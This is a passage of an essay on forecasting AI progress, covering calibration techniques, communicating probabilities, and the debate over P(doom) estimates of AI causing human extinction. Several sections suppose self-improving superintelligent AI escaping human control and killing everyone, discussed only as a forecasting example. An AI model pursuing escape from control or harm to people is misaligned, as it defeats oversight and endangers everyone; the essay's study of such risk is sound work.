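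On the question about US firms, an AI system could look for similar surveys from other countries, collect figures on how fast firms adopted cloud services, and check the arithmetic of the three curves. A person can verify the results of these tasks. On the 2040 question, it could rank occupations by how hard they seem for AI and explain the ranking, which would show which occupations are most likely to keep AI from meeting the "every" in the definition. Its overall percentage for 2040 deserves less weight, because no AI forecaster has a record on questions that far ahead, and it may have taken its number from the same surveys everyone else uses.

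## Checking the number for hype and for dismissal

The forecaster now has estimates of about 44% for the question about US firms and between 24% and 30% for the 2040 question. Both depend on a series of judgements, such as how much weight to give each adoption curve. Someone who wants the technology to succeed, or who is tired of hearing about it, can lean the same way in every judgement without noticing.

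### What pushes estimates up

A demonstration shows a system succeeding at a task its makers chose. Someone who has watched an AI build a working app in five minutes will remember the app more vividly than any failed attempts. A sign of hype is that they can describe the demonstration in detail but don't know how often the system fails at similar tasks.

People also confuse a working prototype with adoption. If someone makes this mistake on the 2030 question, all their reasons will be about what AI can do, although the question is about what firms report.

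Money or status tied to the technology affects ordinary forecasters as well as company leaders. An employee with shares in an AI company has a stake in the answer, and so does a consultant who has told clients for years that AI will transform their business. A forecaster who would find a number half as high disappointing or awkward, rather than just surprising, probably has a stake too.

### What pushes estimates down

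Earlier false alarms make people dismiss new claims. Herbert Simon's and Marvin Minsky's predictions of human-level machines failed decades ago, and those failures are evidence. But a forecaster who started from Laplace's rule has already counted the years without success and shouldn't lower the estimate for them again. One sign of dismissal is an objection that would have sounded just as good the year before the technology arrived, such as "they've been saying this for sixty years".

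Some people treat a strange-sounding forecast as an unlikely one. They say it sounds like science fiction but can't name the step that would fail. The writer Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, describes a futurist's dilemma in which any believable prediction will be wrong and any correct one unbelievable. Kelly exaggerates, since the believable rule that current trends continue did well in the 2022 tournament, but he is right that a correct forecast can sound absurd.

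Another error is to judge a future technology by today's flaws. A flaw matters to the 2040 question only if it is likely to remain by then. Someone who cites an AI's silly mistake should know whether the previous year's systems made it more often. If they have never checked, they are probably giving the mistake too much weight.

Finally, a person may give a low number because a high one would make them look credulous. The clearest sign is that they say 10% in a meeting but would privately bet at 30%. In an AI company, the social pressure may instead be to give a high number, and the private number may be lower.

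Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, distinguished two kinds of dismissal in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), part of which appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible, although others had already published all the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster can't conceive of the discovery or the use that will matter. Clarke's example is the chief engineer of the British post office, who thought Britain didn't need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys.

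Clarke's examples are selected, as in any list of famous mistakes, but his distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination is useful because they have different remedies. Someone who suspects a failure of nerve can write out the argument and find the step they reject. This doesn't work for a failure of imagination, because nobody can list the uses they haven't imagined. The only protection is to reserve some probability for futures that no model covers, as the catch-all rows did in the earlier estimates.

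### Comparing the event with an urn

One way to test an estimate is to compare two bets that would pay the same prize in January 2041. The first wins if AI that meets the 2040 definition exists in time. The second wins if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If someone who says 30% prefers the urn bet when 30 balls are red, their actual probability is below 30%. They can then imagine fewer red balls until they have no preference between the bets. If that happens at 22 red balls, their probability is 22%.

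The comparison avoids some of the problems with real bets, because the person risks nothing and both prizes arrive on the same day. But on the 2040 question, a person who thinks such an AI would make everyone rich may still value the prize less in the future where the first bet wins, and so prefer the urn for a reason unrelated to probability.

There is little evidence that the urn makes anyone more accurate. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes earlier experiments in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were absolutely certain, yet were willing to risk money on those answers. They would presumably also have chosen to bet on their answers rather than on drawing a red ball from an urn with 95 of them. So the urn can show whether a number matches what a person expects, but not whether the expectation is reasonable. It should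 help most with very small probabilities, which people find hard to tell apart.

### Writing reasons against the answer

There is better evidence for writing down reasons why one's answer might be wrong. Koriat and colleagues gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, people answered some questions normally. For others, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. On those questions, their confidence matched their accuracy much better, although they were still overconfident when they were at least 90% sure.

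In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one or two reasons before giving a probability. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration. Writing a reason in favour had no effect, probably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Writing one of each did not help significantly, and in that group the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason in favour. People also found it hard to argue against their own answers. The researchers left out 11 of the 66 people asked to do so, because they had written only or mostly reasons in favour.

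Considering the opposite seems to work better than trying harder to be objective. In two experiments, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that it corrected people's biases more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. It can also weaken an anchor: Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested value influenced experts less when they listed arguments against it. A forecaster who has just read a famous person's date for human-level AI could likewise list arguments against that date.

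When the answer is 30%, it is less clear what to argue against. The person is leaning towards no, so arguing against that would mean listing reasons why the AI will arrive, which would probably move the estimate towards 50%. That suits a quiz with two answers, but it could produce hype about a technology with a low base rate. It seems better to argue against the change from the starting number. Someone who started with the 16% from Laplace's rule and ended at 30% should list reasons not to have gone up, and someone who ended at 5% should list reasons not to have gone down.

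Listing reasons why a forecast could be wrong may not help people with a stake in the outcome. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports that lawyers who predicted the results of their own cases were no better calibrated after listing reasons why they might not achieve their goals. A forecaster whose career depends on AI is in a similar position, and would do better to ask someone with no stake to write the list.

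### Imagining that it happened, and that it didn't

Another test is to imagine that the deadline has passed and explain the outcome. For the 2030 question, the forecaster supposes that the Census Bureau has reported 53% and writes down why. Perhaps accounting and payroll programs all gained AI features, and the owners of small firms began to count them as AI use. Then the forecaster supposes that the share never passed 37%. Perhaps many small firms tried a chatbot, found little use for it and stopped.

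In 1989 the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people give more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain than when they treat it as merely possible. But having more reasons doesn't make the resulting probability more accurate, and explaining an event can by itself make it seem more likely.

Research on hindsight bias supports explaining both outcomes. After an event, people can't recapture how uncertain they felt beforehand. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) says more than 800 scholarly papers have discussed this bias. Koriat and colleagues note that neither warning people about it nor urging them to work harder reduced it. But it shrank greatly when people wrote a short account of how they would have explained the outcome that did not happen. Those experiments concerned past events, so they only indirectly support using the method for forecasts.

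The stories should include awkward details, because people tend to imagine a standard version of the future. According to *Prototypical prospection* (2012), imagined futures are more typical of their kind than remembered pasts, partly because real events constrain what people remember. For the 2040 question, "AI became superhuman" is too vague, so the story has to include how AI came to outperform nine in ten air traffic controllers at an affordable price, and who agreed to test it.

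### Spreading the probability over every outcome

For a quantity such as the share of firms using AI, the forecaster can also divide all the possible values into bands and give each band a probability. The mortgage company Freddie Mac once had an online calculator that asked homebuyers how much their home's value would change each year and rejected any number below zero. US house prices fell from 2007 to 2010, a possibility that a complete set of bands would have included.

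In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked 103 people to predict the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. When people gave a range they were 90% sure of, it contained the true temperature 74% of the time. When they instead divided 100% among nine temperature bands, and the researchers calculated a 90% range from their answers, it contained the true temperature 88% of the time. In a second experiment, in Washington, the rates were 29% and 74%, so the bands greatly reduced overprecision but did not eliminate it.

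However, Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people put some probability on every band because the form seemed to require it. In ten studies, they asked people for a best guess about a football game or other people's preferences, had some of them assign a probability to each band of possible answers, and then asked everyone how confident they were in their guess. The researchers expected assigning probabilities to reduce confidence, but it usually raised confidence slightly. Most people had put more than half of their probability on the three bands nearest their guess, and seeing this seems to have convinced them that they had been right.

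These results are compatible, because people can give wider ranges and still become surer of their best guess. A forecaster who needs a range benefits from a wider one that contains the truth more often, whatever the reason for widening it. But filling in the bands is not a good check on the best guess. Hu and Simmons suggest that considering other outcomes isn't enough, and that a method may have to convince people those outcomes are likelier than they thought. The forecaster could therefore write a short story for the highest and lowest bands before filling in any numbers.

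For the 2030 question, the result might look like this.

| Share of US firms using AI at the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 22% | 6% |
| 22% to just under 30% | 13% |
| 30% to just under 40% | 18% |
| 40% to just under 50% | 21% |
| 50% to just under 60% | 20% |
| 60% to just under 70% | 12% |
| 70% or more | 10% |

### Consistency tests

The top three bands add up to 42%, which fits the overall estimate of 44%. The share could reach 50% in 2029 and then fall back, so reaching 50% at any time must be at least as likely as being there at the end of 2030. A narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that contains it. Someone who gives 30% to AI that outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation has to give at least 30% to AI that does so in most of them. The AI researchers who gave a much later date for every occupation than for every task broke this rule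 as a group.

A later deadline also can't have a lower probability than an earlier one. Few people break this rule when they see both dates together, but their numbers can still imply something they don't believe. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that the AI arrives by 2040 and a 32% chance that it arrives by 2060. That leaves a 70% chance that it hasn't arrived by 2040, and in that case they are giving it only a 2/70 chance, or about 3%, of arriving in the next twenty years. Someone who thinks that is too low should lower the first number or raise the second.

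A conflict between two numbers doesn't show which one is wrong, and numbers that pass every consistency test can still all be much too high.

### Predictable updating

Another consistency test compares today's probability with the ones a person expects to hold later. Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step estimate of AI catastrophe appeared earlier, explains it in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Today's probability must equal the average of the possible later probabilities, with each weighted by how likely the person is to end up there. If someone sees a 30% chance of moving to 70% and a 70% chance of moving to 20%, they should be at

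$$0.3 \times 70\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 35\%$$

If they say 25% today, they are leaving out something they already know.

Under this rule, people can still predict which way their estimate will probably move. Carlsmith's example concerns GPT-6, which was a hypothetical future model in 2023. Suppose someone thinks it is 80% likely to be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 42%. It will probably rise by 8 points, but there is a 20% chance that it will fall by 32, so the average expected change is zero.

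The rule also limits how far a person can expect their estimate to move. Nobody should give more than a 50% chance that their probability will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold. Otherwise those futures alone would pull the average above today's number. Someone who gives 2% to the 2040 question should therefore give at most a 20% chance of ever being at 10%. The same limit applies near certainty, so someone at 98% should give at most a 20% chance of ever falling to 90%.

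Carlsmith's own estimate failed this test. His original 5% included a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would be possible and affordable to build. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8%, so he was implicitly expecting to put the risk at about 8% if such systems arrived. When he imagined facing machines that outperform people in science and strategy, he expected to be much more worried than that, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

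A forecaster can do the same with the 2040 question. Someone whose estimate is 30% might also think it 60% likely that AI will complete most month-long software projects without help by the end of 2028, and might say that they would then raise their 2040 estimate to 60%. The futures where AI succeeds then contribute 60% of 60%, or 36%, to today's estimate, which is more than 30% even without counting the futures where AI falls short. The forecaster has to raise today's estimate or change one of the other two numbers.

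Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already consider likely. Someone at 30% thinks the AI probably won't arrive in time, so a feeling that every new model will impress them more may be a sign of dismissal. There are exceptions. In an example he takes from Katja Grace, a boat is 80% likely to be heading for a waterfall, and 10% of such waterfalls are deadly, so the passengers' risk of death is 8%. If they pass the place where a sign would have ruled out a waterfall, and there is no sign, their risk rises to 10%, as they had good reason to expect. But it shouldn't rise to 50%, because they already knew about the river.

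### When the feeling lags behind the argument

Carlsmith expected language models to improve quickly, but he was still surprised when he first used the newer ones. He compares this to young men who go to war knowing the trenches will be unpleasant but are unprepared for what they find. His gut feeling depended on what was in front of him and left out much of what he already knew. So if someone has no feeling that AI will transform work by 2040, that is only weak evidence that it won't.

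Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more by then. This conflicts somewhat with the warning about vivid demonstrations, and he concedes that it is a judgement call. Someone with a fear of flying may know they will panic on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate of a crash today. His argument is also about danger, which people may understand better up close. Whether AI can do 90% of an accountant's work is a more ordinary factual question, and being amazed by a system doesn't answer it. Before a demonstration, the forecaster can write down what they expect to see. If they were nearly certain of what the system would do, and it does just that, their estimate should hardly change, however they feel afterwards.

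Feelings also fluctuate, as Carlsmith reports his own level of worry does. A commenter on his essay calculated that someone who follows the rule should have less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Someone whose estimate swings like this every week is probably remembering different arguments on different days, as Grace also suggested to Carlsmith. Averaging the estimates from several days should help, as it does with repeated guesses.

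Resistance to an argument deserves more weight when it comes from relevant experience with quick feedback, when the person can find a specific cue behind it, or when it persists after long use of the technology. Someone who has used AI agents at work every day for a year, and still feels that the agents won't replace their colleagues, may have noticed problems they haven't put into words. The same feeling in someone who has only read about the agents may just mean that the idea is unfamiliar. Resistance may also be a useful defence when someone is pressing a person to ignore their doubts.

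## Stating the estimate to other people

A forecaster who estimates a 44% probability may still tell colleagues only that the event is "a real possibility". Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words. According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), words feel more natural to them, and exact numbers can seem too precise. But people attach very different probabilities to the same words, usually without noticing.

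### One phrase, many probabilities

In March 1951 a US intelligence report called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls answering about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20, so members who disagreed about whether an attack was likely had approved the same wording.

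Kent drew up a scale of five phrases, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, complained that he was giving language false precision. They also argued that many readers wouldn't notice exact meanings however carefully a writer chose the words. Kent conceded this second point, and his campaign for the scale failed.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar misunderstanding before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote this thought people would understand it as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

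The phrase "a real possibility" is no clearer. In *How much better can we get*, Tetlock gives a range of 22% to 89% for it. Specialists can disagree just as much about a word they use at work. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, including one who took it to mean 8 slopes in 100.

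Readers often misjudge probability words even when an official scale defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, "likely" for those above 66%, "unlikely" for those below 33% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the intended probability. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Letting people consult the official scale freely helped only a little. Printing the range next to the word in every sentence worked better, but 41% of the estimates still fell outside the official range, compared with 53% without it.

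Budescu and other colleagues later repeated the test with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. Part of the mismatch comes from the scale, because people don't normally reserve "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. When Budescu and his colleagues based the scale's boundaries on how people use the words, about 40% of readings matched the scale, up from 26%.

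This matters most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. In the 2009 study, the median interpretation of "very unlikely" was 33% when no number was given with it. Someone who gives a technology a 5% chance and calls it "very unlikely" could leave a listener with a much higher estimate, and so spread hype unintentionally. It is safer to say "5%" and use words only to explain it.

### What rounding costs

The usual objection to numbers is that they imply more precision than the speaker has. Friedman and colleagues quote an intelligence textbook's question about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. They tested the objection with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015.

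They calculated Brier scores for the original forecasts, then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider category and scored it again. With three categories, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. If the extra detail had been noise, rounding would not have made the scores worse. For each question, they calculated the percentage by which rounding raised a group's Brier score. The table shows each group's average original score and the average of those percentages.

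| Forecasters | Original score | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | +3.3% | +18% | +49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +40% | +236% | +562% |

The superforecasters lost the most accuracy because their forecasts contained the most useful detail. The average losses exaggerate the effect, since the superforecasters' scores were often close to zero. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding to only two categories turns it into 25%, which scores 0.0625, over 150 times worse. The superforecasters' median losses were smaller, at 10%, 55% and 142%. But they also lost accuracy when Friedman and colleagues rounded only their forecasts near 50%, so the result doesn't depend on extreme probabilities.

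Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories each person could use without a detectable loss of accuracy. That number was about three for a typical untrained person working alone and 11.3 for the average superforecaster. Training and teamwork each raised it slightly, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

As a group, the untrained forecasters lost accuracy with only three categories, though a small loss is hard to detect in one person's record. The study therefore doesn't show that ordinary people should just say "low", "medium" or "high". A forecast for 2040 probably supports less detail than the forecasts in the study, but the study can't show how much, because its forecasts were for events 76 days away on average.

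Modest rounding does little harm to a forecast's score. Reporting q when one believes p adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points therefore adds at most 0.0006, and rounding to the nearest ten adds at most 0.0025, or about 1% of the score for always saying 50%. An ordinary person can reasonably use steps of five or ten points in the middle of the scale. Smaller steps matter more near the ends. Rounding 2% up to 5% makes a risk sound two and a half times as large, and rounding it down to 0% implies there is no risk. The unrounded number is still worth keeping for later calculations and scoring.

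### How easily the number would move

Rounding is also a poor way to tell people that an estimate is shaky, because "about 40%" could come from a careful study or a moment's thought. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, proposes keeping the best estimate and adding how resilient it is, meaning how little the person expects it to change with more evidence or thought. In his example, someone says 0.37 but adds that an hour's thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two.

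The earlier example of a fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction shows what this adds. Suppose the biased coin favours one side 80% of the time. If its first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 68%, while for the fair coin it stays at 50%. A listener who knows which kind of 50% they have been given can judge whether more evidence is worth waiting for.

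A statement of resilience also has to be consistent with the rule that today's probability equals the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their likelihood. If an estimate of 37% will either double to 74% or halve to 18.5%, the chance of doubling has to be one in three.

Adding "low confidence" to an estimate can mislead people. Friedman and colleagues note that many foreign policy analysts use probability and confidence interchangeably, so someone who hears "30%, with low confidence" may conclude that the real number is below 30%. A range such as "20% to 40%" is also ambiguous unless the speaker explains what would move the estimate to either end.

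### Conditions and the chance of "never"

A percentage may also depend on an unstated condition. Someone who says "50% by 2035" may be assuming that investment keeps growing and no war interrupts the work. If they think this assumption has a 60% chance of holding, and the technology has a 10% chance without it, their overall probability is 34%.

A date can also leave out the possibility that the event never happens, as the LEAP panel's median of 2050 did. The speaker can prevent this by giving separate probabilities that the event happens by that date, happens later, or never happens.

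### The P(doom) figures of September 2026

In September 2026 an estimate that lacked most of these details became international news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI do what people intend), replied that he and others really believed AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), people were soon asking more questions about P(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

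Hubinger's statement had an event and a deadline, which many forecasts lack. But ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and he stated the main condition separately. In Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he says that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from AI that improves itself. Anyone who saw only the headline could have thought he meant today's chatbots.

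Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, says 10%, most non-technical people hear an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Hubinger did say "I personally think", but a listener can easily miss those words. Geoffrey Hinton was more explicit about the weakness of such figures when he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Listeners can tell from this warning that his 10% has very little resilience.

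The economist Tim Harford, who quotes Hinton's remark in the Financial Times, doubts that exchanging P(doom) figures helps, and asks whether this "ritual exchange" starts serious conversations about AI or avoids them. He says people make forecasts to pass the time, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to make decisions. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form it would take. Even a correct forecast would not have prepared them for laptops and game consoles.

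That criticism of bare numbers is fair, and it is a good reason to explain how the event would happen. Whether such numbers should guide policy is a separate question, but stating the exact event and date can show whether people disagree. Harford reports that AI forecasters in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook gave less than a 5% chance that AI would kill around a billion people by 2050. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger's figure conflicts with theirs.

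Other figures seem to conflict only because they cover different outcomes and periods. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts in which three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050 at 60% to 80%. Someone could agree with them and still put the risk of extinction by 2036 at 11%.

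A usable version of Hubinger's statement might read as follows. The probabilities are invented, because he did not give them.

> I think there is about a 15% chance that AI will have killed all humans by September 2036. Nearly all of this comes from AI that improves itself until it is far more capable than people. I think there is a 50% chance that such AI will exist by then, and a 30% chance that it kills everyone if it does, because nobody yet has a reliable way to control it. Today's models add very little to the risk. This is my own judgement, and another month of study could easily move me to 5% or 25%.

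A listener can now disagree with one part and keep the rest. Someone who thinks such AI is only 10% likely by 2036, but accepts the 30%, gets a risk of 3%. The two people can then discuss how soon AI might improve itself, which is more useful than arguing about whether 15% sounds too high.

### The two examples stated in full

A complete statement is too long for most conversations, where the event, date and number may have to do. It belongs in a report, or in reply to anyone who asks what the number means. For the question about US firms, the forecaster can round 44% to 45%:

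> I think there is about a 45% chance that the Census Bureau's business survey will report that at least half of US firms used AI in a survey period ending by 31 December 2030. This assumes that the bureau doesn't change which uses of AI it asks about. My main reason is that the share rose from 18% to 22% in about eight months, and the same pace would bring it close to half by the deadline. Weighing my present evidence differently would probably change my estimate by about five points, but new data could change it much more. I will raise it to about 60% if the share reaches 30% by the end of 2027, and lower it to about 30% if it doesn't. I think these two outcomes are equally likely.

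The estimates for the 2040 question ran from 24% to 30%, and the LEAP panel's overall figure was about 22%, so 25% is a reasonable number to state:

> I think there is about a 25% chance that, by 31 December 2040, AI on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour will outperform strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. An expert panel would decide by majority vote in January 2041 whether this had happened. I think there is a 55% chance that it happens later this century, and a 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. My main reason is that AI is improving quickly on tests but seems to be improving more slowly at real work, and the answer would be no if AI fell short in even one occupation. New evidence could easily change my estimate, because the history of other technologies suggests about 10% and recent AI progress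 suggests about 50%. I think there is a one-in-three chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will be able to do most week-long tasks of AI companies' own researchers without help. If it can, I will raise my estimate to about 45%. If it can't, I will lower it to about 15%.

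## Whether to give a number at all for an unprecedented technology

Some critics doubt that anyone should give a number like the 25% in the 2040 estimate, even when the estimate is stated in full. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the case against numbers for a more extreme event, human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on such estimates.

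### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

They object only to using extinction forecasts to justify government restrictions. They don't mind people making such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to give reasons, because listeners can ignore the odds, but a company can't ignore a law that stops it from releasing its AI model.

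Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past frequencies, a theory, or an appeal to the forecaster's own judgement. Car insurers use past frequencies. Their estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is good enough for them. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Every forecast has this problem of choosing which past cases to count, known as the reference class problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too severe here for any estimate to be useful.

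Even a large data set may not make an estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular mathematical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But if the curve bends down very slightly beyond the largest known attacks, the chance could be a thousand times lower.

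A good theory can sometimes fill such a gap. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one will occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some models assume that human-level AI will need about as much computing as the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than asteroid physics. The assumption also doesn't address whether people would lose control of such AI.

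That leaves judgement, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster. A good forecasting record alone is not enough reason to trust such an estimate. Few people would believe someone who had called many elections correctly but then announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

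Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring forecasts can't reveal who exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

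These numbers are so large mainly because the two people forecast different events, so luck affects their scores separately. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score, with the same assumptions. If every event also has a true probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough. A tournament could include a thousand questions about unlikely events, so this kind of exaggeration is detectable. But the test would only show who exaggerates small risks in general, and extinction by AI might not be a small risk.

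They suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of their range. The selection argument is plausible, though it doesn't show how large the bias is. The scoring argument is weaker, because under a proper score forecasters do best on average by reporting the mean of the values they consider possible, which is also the right number to bet on.

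### The case for giving a number

Scott Alexander defended giving probabilities for one-off events in a post on Astral Codex Ten. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay came out later, say they largely agree with it. Alexander imagines a team of experts who study every plan for reaching Mars and conclude, without a formal model, that people probably won't land there by 2050. Nobody would object to that conclusion, and Alexander sees a percentage as just a more exact way of stating it.

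Alexander accepts that people should treat probabilities about AI as more tentative than probabilities about Mars. But he argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world would have to say 50%. Most people find that absurd, which shows they do know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

The 50% is debatable, because someone who knows nothing about the outcome has no basis for choosing how to divide up the possibilities. They could count three outcomes (AI causes extinction, something else does, or nothing does) and give each a third. A modest-sounding number can also be far too high. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows little about volcanoes. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance of one at 5%. The scientific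 estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Someone who says 5% for a technology just to avoid sounding certain could make the same mistake.

Forecasters also defend numbers because they make disagreements easier to examine. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction by AI at 1 in a million and another puts it at 10%, and both say they would worry more if an AI-assisted attack shut down a national power grid. If the first person would then raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000, they can give such an attack at most a 0.1% chance today, because their current estimate should equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If the other person thinks an attack is quite likely, the two also disagree about a nearer event, which they wouldn't have learned from calling the risk "negligible" or "serious".

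The two sides are largely answering different questions, so both can be right. Alexander defends a person's right to express a belief as a number, while Narayanan and Kapoor deny that a government may restrict people because of such an estimate.

They disagree more about what to do when nobody can justify a number. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that policies should also do some good if the risk is high, and asked how the two could be so confident about the effect of restrictions. Their confidence is also a judgement about an unprecedented future, with no past frequencies to support it. They are entitled to place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, but this is a political view and doesn't make the risk any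 smaller.

Another reader objected that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no clear baseline, a problem that a better estimate wouldn't solve. For an asteroid, the baseline is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect it. AI has no equivalent because people build it, and making it do what customers want is part of building a good product. Readers can therefore rarely tell which precautions a P(doom) figure assumes unless the forecaster states them.

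The argument is much weaker against forecasts of most technology shifts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting milestones and economic effects, because a forecaster can build a relevant record on these. The question about US firms is a forecast of this kind. The 2040 question is harder to defend, because it has no close precedents and a panel must judge the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a clearly defined question can be of little use. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by exam results, which they think makes it nearly useless for policy.

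### Uncertainty without numbers

Economists had similar doubts long before AI. In 1921 Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes wrote that for matters such as the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" (quoted in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, 2010). John Kay and Mervyn King's "radical uncertainty" (2020) also covers situations where people can't think of all the relevant events. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the most advanced AI creates this kind of uncertainty.

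Followers of Ramsey and de Finetti reply that people have to act anyway, and their choices imply odds. Alexander illustrates this with a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no model of alien visits, but would probably put the military on alert and wouldn't alert the banana plantations. Alexander concludes that the president thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

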